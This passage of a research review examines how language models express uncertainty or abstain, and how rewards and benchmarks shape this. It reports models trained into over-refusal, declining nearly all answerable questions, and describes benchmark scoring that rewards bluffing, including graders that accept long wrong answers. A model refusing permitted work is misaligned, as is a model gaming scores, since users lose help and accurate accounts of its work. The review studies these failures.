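The best results so far come from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their method, RLMF, works as follows:

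1. The model answers a question and gives a confidence for each sentence.
2. Repeated sampling shows how consistent each sentence is. The reward depends mainly on how closely the stated confidence matches this consistency, with smaller parts of the design protecting accuracy, calibration and format.
3. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores will match. If a response matches better than average, training gives it up to twice the weight, depending on how accurate this prediction was.
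4. After training, a separate model rewrites the numbers as verbal hedges.

The table shows average results on ten datasets for two models with 8 billion parameters, before the rewriting step. Liu and colleagues revised the hedging score, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The prompt, from *MetaFaith* (2025), gives the model examples of hedges and describes an agent that is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty.

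| Method | Llama 3.1: hedging score / accuracy | Qwen3: hedging score / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 / 31% | 0.54 / 55% |
| Prompt | 0.67 / 28% | 0.63 / 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 / 31% | 0.67 / 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without step 3 | 0.77 / 40% | 0.51 / 59% |
| RLMF | 0.84 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |

RLMF scored highest for both models without reducing accuracy, although it trained on only 2,000 questions from one dataset. In the same tests, Qwen3 lost 17 points of accuracy after fine-tuning on hedged answers, far more than Eikema and colleagues had found with other models. Step 3 made a large difference for Qwen3, but it also gives matching confidence more weight relative to accuracy and format, so some of its benefit may come from that extra weight rather than from better self-assessment.

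RLMF's results depend on which questions are used. Liu and colleagues chose questions for which the model rated its own hedging highest or lowest. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3 still scored 0.76 for hedging, but its accuracy dropped to 23%.

Larger commercial models did worse at hedging, even with the special prompt. GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. But they were much more accurate, answering 69% to 78% of the questions correctly. A user who just wants the right answer would be better off with one of them than with a small model that hedges well.

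In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without reasoning training and found that the training did not by itself make their hedges more faithful. Prompts that had helped other models mostly failed as well.

Their results also raise a difficulty for this whole line of research, because different ways of estimating a model's confidence can give very different results. They estimated confidence from the model's internal activity, from its next-token probabilities, and by resampling each step of its reasoning. On a very hard exam where the model QwQ-32B got only 11% of the questions right, the three estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. If the estimates differ this much, a hedge can match one and miss another. RLMF's high scores show that the trained model's stated confidence matches the consistency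 of its samples, which is also what the training rewarded.

### How scores treat hedged answers

A grader of short answers has to decide whether a hedged answer counts as an attempt. If the third model in the calibration table stated its 50 confident answers plainly and began the other 50 with "I'm not sure, but", this decision would affect how half its answers are graded.

| Grading rule | Correct / wrong / not attempted | Accuracy when answering | Hallucination rate | Index |
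|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers are attempts | 60 / 40 / 0 | 60% | 100% | +20 |
| Hedged answers are not attempts | 45 / 5 / 50 | 90% | 9% | +40 |

Both rows use the same responses. SimpleQA applies the first rule to a single hedged guess. The second rule rewards hedging but gives no credit for the 15 hedged answers that were right. It also treats "I'm not sure, but 1954" the same as "I don't know", which removes the reason for hedging.

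Another problem is that simple text matching doesn't account for stated confidence. Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response, so "It is unlikely that it was 1954" and "It is certain that it was 1954" get the same credit.

For long answers, many researchers use FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, or a similar measure. These measures, like LongWiki in the HalluLens benchmark, split a text into claims and check each one against a source. The score is the share of claims that are true.

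In a hypothetical biography with ten claims, seven are true. The model is confident about five of the claims, all true, and doubtful about the other five, two of which are true.

| Change to the biography | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Delete the five doubtful claims | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Make the three false claims vaguer, such as "in the 1940s" for a wrong year | 10 | 10 | 100% |
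| Mark the five doubtful claims as doubtful | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Deleting the doubtful claims raises the score to 100%, but the reader loses two true facts. Making those claims vague raises the score just as much. Marking them as doubtful may help the reader most but doesn't change the score. Training a model to raise this score may therefore produce one that gives less information. Also reporting the number of true claims would reveal the deletions but not the vagueness.

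Band and colleagues saw a similar effect in their biographies. Even before reinforcement learning, their hedging model had a higher share of true claims than the model rewarded for correctness. They attribute this to its claims being less precise but still true. They also adapted FActScore to account for hedges by giving each claim a probability based on its wording and measuring calibration across all the claims. Under this measure, marking each of the five doubtful claims in the example as 40% likely would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five are true.

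### Pressure from raters and reward models

People respond strongly to the wording of a hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
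| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

If readers ignore every answer that begins "I'm not sure", hedging loses the doubtful answers just as abstaining does. Numerical confidence scores may work better. In an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues with 181 participants, people agreed with a model more often when it showed higher confidence, provided the scores were informative, and did not adjust to random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did little for average accuracy.

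This sensitivity could also distort training, because a reward model would learn any preference that raters have for confident wording. Nahar and colleagues' satisfaction ratings are consistent with this, but they concern refusals, not hedges.

There is better evidence that post-training as a whole makes models overconfident. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which pretrained models were well calibrated and post-training made their calibration worse. Human raters can't be the only cause, because Damani and colleagues used a correctness reward with no raters, and it also worsened calibration on new subjects. The damage may be partly reversible, since Band and colleagues note that rescaling a model's answer probabilities with a single adjustable number restores their calibration on multiple-choice questions.

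One proposed correction changes the reward model. According to Damani and colleagues, Leng et al. (2025) include stated confidence scores in the reward model's training data, which could teach it to favor high confidence only when the answer is good. Stengel-Eskin et al. (2024) instead use a second model as a listener and base the first model's reward on the listener's estimate of the first model's confidence. RLCR uses no human preferences. It checks answers against a reference, so it works only for questions with a known answer.

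Yona and colleagues also respond to the objection that users dislike constant hedging. They suggest expressing doubt only about the uncertain part of a response, such as one date or one line of code, and leaving the rest unhedged. Neither FActScore's original scoring nor a rater who prefers confident text would reward this.

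## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining

A model that learned to say "I don't know" from fine-tuning examples can stop doing so in the next stage of training. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining scores the same as a mistake.

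A common algorithm for this stage, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Training makes responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model gives one right answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions. The average reward is 0.125, so the right answer is 0.875 above it, and the wrong answers and abstentions are all 0.125 below. If none of the eight responses is right, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This reward can therefore discourage abstaining but never encourage it.

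### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this loss in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using a right-or-wrong reward. Before and after training, they tested the models on unanswerable questions, instructing them to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. All four models declined fewer questions after training. On a set of unanswerable word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after.

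To restore the behaviour, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive integers starting with 1. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so more than one answer fits. On altered problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. About 13% of the alterations the researchers checked were faulty, so some examples probably rewarded the wrong response.

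The table compares ordinary training with training in which altered problems made up 10% of the data. The last column is the average of the published scores on five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | Unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on answerable maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
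| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The three larger models learned to decline most of the unanswerable problems and lost two to four points of accuracy. The smallest model did not decline many until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further. When the share was half, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

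Shi and colleagues conclude from the models' 99% score on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But every answerable question in their tests was mathematical, so a model that declined almost any factual question would have scored just as well. The reward also gave no credit for abstaining on an answerable problem, however hard, so the models had a reason to guess when they couldn't solve one.

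### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, while others omit essential information. For example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A judge model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, classified each response as an abstention or not. It counted answers with suitable caveats as abstentions, which is a broader definition than most.

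The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to abstain.

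The 24% drop is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned through SFT on another model's reasoning. The Tülu 3 series allows a closer test because it has a published version after each training stage. Abstention improved in most scenarios during SFT and DPO, then worsened after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. However, SFT sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context.

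A right-or-wrong reward does not always reduce abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three rewards on models that already had reasoning training. All three improved abstention. One of them was based only on accuracy, and it reduced the accuracy of answers by just 0.02. After their earlier training, these models may have abstained so rarely that the reward could not reduce abstention much further.

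### A reward with three values

The obvious remedy is to give abstentions a reward between those for right and wrong answers. A common choice is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For the group of eight responses described earlier, the average is (1 − 4) ÷ 8, or −0.375. The abstentions are now above average, so training encourages them. This happens whenever a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, so developers don't have to label in advance which questions the model should decline.

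When a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores *r*, the answering threshold derived earlier becomes (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. Setting *r* to 0 gives a threshold of 50%, and setting it to −0.5 gives 25%. A model with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average by answering, so it should abstain when *r* is 0 and answer when *r* is −0.5.

If *r* is too low, almost any guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining, much as with a right-or-wrong reward. The model may stop answering altogether if *r* is too high. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones can only vary how often it answers, and if its overall accuracy is below the threshold, it gets the most reward by never answering.

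### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Training used CRAG, a set of factual questions, and testing used CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows the average percentages of right and wrong answers on the four tests. The models declined the remaining questions.

| Training | Llama, with documents | Qwen, with documents | Llama, from memory | Qwen, from memory |
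|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 / 54.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 32.1 / 53.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| SFT on true answers | 41.1 / 58.9 | 40.9 / 59.1 | 24.8 / 75.2 | 21.3 / 78.7 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 48.8 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 9.8 / 11.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 / 47.7 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4 / 18.8 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave the most right answers but declined at most 2% of the questions. Models trained with the three-valued reward gave 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. The three-valued reward is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.13 to 0.29 points, depending on the model and test. Compared with the same models before this training, those trained with the three-valued reward gave at least 32 fewer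 wrong answers per 100 questions and at most about four fewer right ones. Llama with documents gave more right answers than before.

The researchers also varied the abstention reward. These results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

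Wei and colleagues prefer the middle setting because it has the highest score when they subtract wrong answers from right ones. That score gives no credit for abstentions. If an abstention were worth half a point, the setting with the highest reward would have scored higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The choice depends on how useful an "I don't know" is to the people who receive it.

All these results depend on accurate grading during training. When the researchers replaced the model that graded answers with a simple text-matching rule, Llama declined 96% of the questions and got none right. A strict rule marks many correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so answering earns much less reward than it would under accurate grading.

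### When models stop answering

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* that the same reward can affect two models very differently. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

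| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Without the fifth option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. Its behaviour changed abruptly once the threshold rose above that level, and at a reward of 0.3 it stopped answering. Qwen's original accuracy of 67.5% was above every threshold in the table, and Qwen kept answering more than half of the questions. Developers therefore need to know roughly how accurate a model is before choosing its abstention reward.

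A reward of 0 for abstaining cut Granite's right answers by two thirds. Qwen gave clearly fewer wrong answers only at a reward of 0.3, where, per 100 questions, it avoided about 17 wrong answers but lost about 17 right ones. Jha and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

A model's accuracy also changes during training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems from the dataset GSM8K. Right answers earned a reward of 1 and abstentions 0. When the model answered, it was right 70% of the time at first, so answering had a positive expected reward only if the penalty for a wrong answer was below about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended two training runs answering at most 3% of the problems.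 A penalty of about 3 was also above the 2.3 limit, but the model kept answering in the one run they tried.

Their explanation is that training makes attempts more successful while the penalty makes them rarer. The model keeps answering if its accuracy passes the threshold before it stops making attempts. In related experiments on logic problems, where the safe option was an unproved claim instead of an abstention, the researchers began with a reward that favoured attempts and later changed it to favour them less. Without that first stage, the models did much worse under the later reward. Developers could try the same with abstention by raising the penalty gradually.

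*KARL* (2026) traces this "abstention trap" to groups of responses early in training. Many of these groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so they push the model towards abstaining before it has improved at the task. *TIAR* (2026) proposes an abstention reward that varies by question, from 1 if every attempted answer in the group is wrong to −1 if every one is right. The threshold stays at 50%, but the reward pushes harder when the model's attempts mostly fail or mostly succeed. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several other studies report such traps or a vanishing learning signal.

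The opposite failure occurs when a model never abstains during training. Granite declined almost none of the open-ended problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it declined none.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe a similar problem in their experiments with Qwen3-14B. In their reward, raising the answering threshold lowers the value of every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount, so if a group contains no abstentions, the change disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. They trained four versions of the model three times each, on only 504 questions per run, and differences between the versions often reversed from one run to the next.

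On TriviaQA, the original model answered 79% of the questions when told the threshold, and 43% of its answers were wrong. The best of the four trained versions answered 28% of the questions, and 22% of its answers were wrong. A separate copy of the model, trained only to judge whether an answer should be shown to the user, did better: it let through answers to 31% of the questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On Natural Questions, every method scored worse than never answering. The separate copy was trained on more questions, so the comparison doesn't rule out better results from reinforcement learning.

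An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues gave a clearer result. Under scoring that penalised mistakes, models trained with a reward that penalised wrong answers scored higher than those trained with a right-or-wrong reward in all six comparisons, across three models and two datasets.

### Fixed examples and changing models

When developers create supervised examples, they decide which questions the model should answer and which it should abstain from, so the labels can go out of date as the model learns (the dynamic conflict described earlier). A reward depends on the model's current answers, so it should start to favour answering once most of those answers are right.

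TruthRL provides some support for this. Its three-valued reward gave a better balance than R-Tuning in every column of the table. However, this version of R-Tuning gave a question the target "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, while the reward's threshold was 50%. Some of the reward's advantage may therefore come from a stricter boundary, whether or not the boundary moved.

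Two further tests better distinguish these explanations. In both, Wei and colleagues used the same 256-sample labels to give extra rewards for abstaining on questions the model originally could not answer. Adding these rewards to the right-or-wrong reward reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%. Adding them to the three-valued reward slightly lowered the score for right answers minus wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers attribute this drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model changed.

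They also compared reinforcement learning with DPO on fixed pairs of responses. After DPO, Llama gave wrong answers to 51.1% of the questions. Collecting new pairs from the updated model lowered the rate of wrong answers to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. With reinforcement learning, the rate was 18.8%.

Other results fit the claim less well. Jha and colleagues added a supervised stage so that Granite would already abstain sometimes when reinforcement learning began. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the true answers with "I don't know". The other version followed the replacement version of R-Tuning.

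| Training on MATH | Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random abstention targets first | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning first | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

Jha and colleagues present the random version as a success because it halved the original model's wrong answers while losing about ten right ones per 100. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, the random stage lost 31 right answers per 100 and avoided only eight wrong ones. The R-Tuning stage did even worse, which the researchers attribute to too many abstention targets. These left the model declining about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began.

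Changing the abstention reward does not always change how often a model abstains if earlier training examples have already taught it when to do so. After the R-Tuning stage, Granite declined only 4% to 8% of MedMCQA questions, whether the reward was −0.5 or 0.1. Without that stage, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 had increased abstentions from none to 78%.

Behaviour learned from examples also changes during SFT. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the examples that most promoted abstention, the increase in abstention was often large early in training and then faded. Rewriting the examples that suppressed abstention sometimes had an effect that grew later in training.

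Preference training on a fixed dataset can also greatly increase refusal without making the responses consistent. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that accept images on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. It compared SFT with DPO and two related methods, ORPO and SimPO. ORPO combines imitation of the preferred response with a penalty on the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of questions refused without any special instruction. The figures in brackets are the highest percentages of mixed responses, which contain both a refusal and an attempted answer, with or without an instruction to refuse when evidence was lacking.

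| Model | No added training | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 (1.8) | 87.7 (30.8) | 83.9 (33.2) | 40.4 (6.3) | 20.0 (2.8) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 (2.4) | 90.3 (22.8) | 87.3 (13.4) | 31.1 (2.1) | 27.7 (3.2) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 (5.3) | 94.9 (17.7) | 94.2 (22.3) | 88.7 (24.1) | 38.9 (7.9) |

SFT and ORPO raised refusal to between 84% and 95%, but in some cases almost a third of the responses were mixed. Mixed responses, such as a statement that the picture doesn't show a person's job followed by a guess at the job, still give the reader an unsupported answer. None of the four methods rewards new responses as the model changes, so the study can't show whether a three-valued reward would do better. It does identify a risk that, with such a reward, a model could earn the abstention reward and still guess if the grader counts any refusal phrase as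 an abstention.

### Effects on mathematics and other abilities

The results on mathematics vary widely with the reward. After training on CRAG, TruthRL's Llama model solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems, up from 83.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. The R-Tuned model, trained on supervised abstention examples from the same factual questions, declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved only 2.4%.

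Shi and colleagues, who trained directly on mathematics, found that scores fell by two to four points on average, and by ten points for one model on a set of 40 competition problems. Rewards for accurate confidence can do much greater harm. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that Qwen3-4B declined about 3% of mathematics problems before training and about 99% after training with either of two such rewards. With a third reward, it declined fewer than 1%.

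In the image study, changes in scores on MMMU, an exam that combines text and images, ranged from −2.2 to +0.9 points, which could be chance. No trained model refused a simple request to describe an image, but a request that easy would catch only the models that refuse most indiscriminately. Evidence on coding and instruction following is scarcer. TruthRL, the hallucination tax study and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* report no results for either, so a developer would have to test both before adopting an abstention reward.

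## What public benchmarks show about released models

Right-or-wrong rewards can train a model to stop abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong benchmarks put similar pressure on developers, who use the scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models.

### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

On a benchmark that gives credit only for right answers, even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of success, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that might give an abstention some credit. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, gives zero both to a broken fix and to an admission that the model couldn't find one. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, also gives no credit for abstaining.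 Even WildBench can score a reply with hallucinations above an abstention. Its graders score replies to real users from 1 to 10, and are told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time. Many benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long, incorrect answers to mathematics problems, so a wrong bluff can still raise a model's score.

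The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic. The claim that this incentive explains why hallucination persists has less support, because Kalai and colleagues documented how benchmarks are scored, not how developers chose between models. OpenAI, where most of them worked, has released a model that scored slightly lower on accuracy than an older one but made far fewer mistakes.

### GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini

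Kalai and colleagues compared GPT-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. They later repeated the test through a public service, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini. They gave the models no scoring rule in one version of the repeat, and in the other they told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
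|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeat, no rule stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Repeat, no rule stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Repeat, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's figures, the newer model gave two fewer right answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy, but the newer model scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

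In the repeat, Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, and GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. The newer model's lower accuracy in the original run therefore came from declining questions, not from being less able to answer them. Comparing GPT-5-mini's two runs also gives an estimate of its false refusals. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about six more right. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. However, those six were still about a quarter of all the questions it could get right.

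OpenAI's models have become more likely to decline questions in some releases and less likely in others. *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which suggested that reasoning might help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined hardly any.

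### Stating the penalty

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. Several exams for people have used such penalties, including India's JEE and GATE and older versions of the American SAT, and candidates usually know the rule before they start.

Hidden penalties are less useful because the model has no information about how confident it should be before answering. A model that answers at 60% confidence does well if a wrong answer loses one point and badly if it loses nine, so no imperfect model is best under every hidden penalty. When the penalty is stated, a model can use one policy for every penalty, answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold that penalty sets. Researchers can check whether a model follows this policy by counting its right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without needing a numerical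 confidence estimate.

Kalai and colleagues want these rules added to tests that developers already use, such as SWE-bench. They expect separate hallucination benchmarks to have little influence as long as guessing still raises scores on the most prominent tests.

The two GPT-5-mini runs strengthen the objection that users rarely state a penalty. A short instruction cut the model's abstentions from 63% to 1.5%, so its behaviour under a stated rule is a poor predictor of its behaviour without one.

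The penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to choose. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Kalai and colleagues argue that an arbitrary penalty is still fair if it is stated in advance. Their scoring also doesn't account for a hedged answer, a vaguer but safer one, or a request for clarification, though each might serve a user better than "I don't know".

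Giving models search tools would not solve the problem, because search can fail and some questions have no answer that anyone could find. In those cases, a test that counts only right answers would still favour guessing.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The main score of AA-Omniscience includes a penalty. Jackson and colleagues made the benchmark at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The first version, released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities.

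An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded some of them. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases fit, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited because it tested knowledge of a particular source rather than its subject. The developers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was difficult.

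The models answer without documents or tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't specify how confident they must be. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would decline many questions that it would gain from attempting under the index's 50% threshold.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers, because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three other models did. Each published score comes from a single run, but ten repeated runs on a sample of models gave almost identical results.

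Only three of the 36 models first tested scored above zero. The table shows four of the 36, with wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | About −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | About −6 |

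Claude 4.1 Opus came first even though Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues also point to Llama 3.1 405B, which beat larger and newer models in the Kimi K2 family because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Llama 3.1 405B also had a low hallucination rate on HalluLens.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, removes questions that had become too easy and renames the index the "net score". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* warns that most models score lower on it because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, removing 20 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50% and its index from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes correct answers.

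The company publishes some of the questions (600 in the first version), so a developer could train on them. If that were common, models would score higher on the public questions than on the private ones. The 86 models tested when version 1.1 came out scored an average of 0.2 points higher on the private questions.

AA-Omniscience also partly addresses the complaint that the main leaderboards leave out hallucination tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as one of nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted measure of general ability.

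### Low hallucination rates and current standings

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in one 2026 listing from Artificial Analysis, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. Small models generally recall few facts, so MiniCPM5-1B probably declined almost every question. A model that got one question right and one wrong out of 100 and declined the other 98 would be safe to use but of little help. Its hallucination rate would also be 1%, with an accuracy of 1% and an index of 0.

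The current standings, on version 1.1, again differ by measure. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both the index (67) and accuracy (79%). Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, though both round to 4%. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, is third at 8%.

The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 57% of the questions it did not get right, though rounding in the published scores means the figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. This hallucination rate is more than ten times that of Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Fable 5.2 has the highest index score.

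Carbon gave at least 12 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.2. It gave at most four wrong answers per 100. If it had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, its index would have placed it in the top three, but Fable 5.2 holds all three places at different effort settings. Carbon's low rate therefore can't come from matching Fable's knowledge and abstaining on everything else. A user who can check answers would probably prefer Fable, while Carbon might suit someone who can't.

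Claude Fable 5.1 combined high accuracy with a high hallucination rate. On the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, a record at the time, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%. It attempted 93.4% of the questions. When it did not give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, but it was correct so often that wrong answers made up only about 24% of all its responses. Claude 4.5 Haiku, with a hallucination rate of 26%, had given nearly as many wrong answers.

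### What changed between versions

Comparing a model with its successor is a rough natural experiment. Accuracy minus the index gives the share of wrong answers, and the remaining questions are those the model declined or answered only partly. The table compares models in three families this way. All scores except those for Fable 5.2 come from the first version of the benchmark.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
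|---|---|---|---|---|---|
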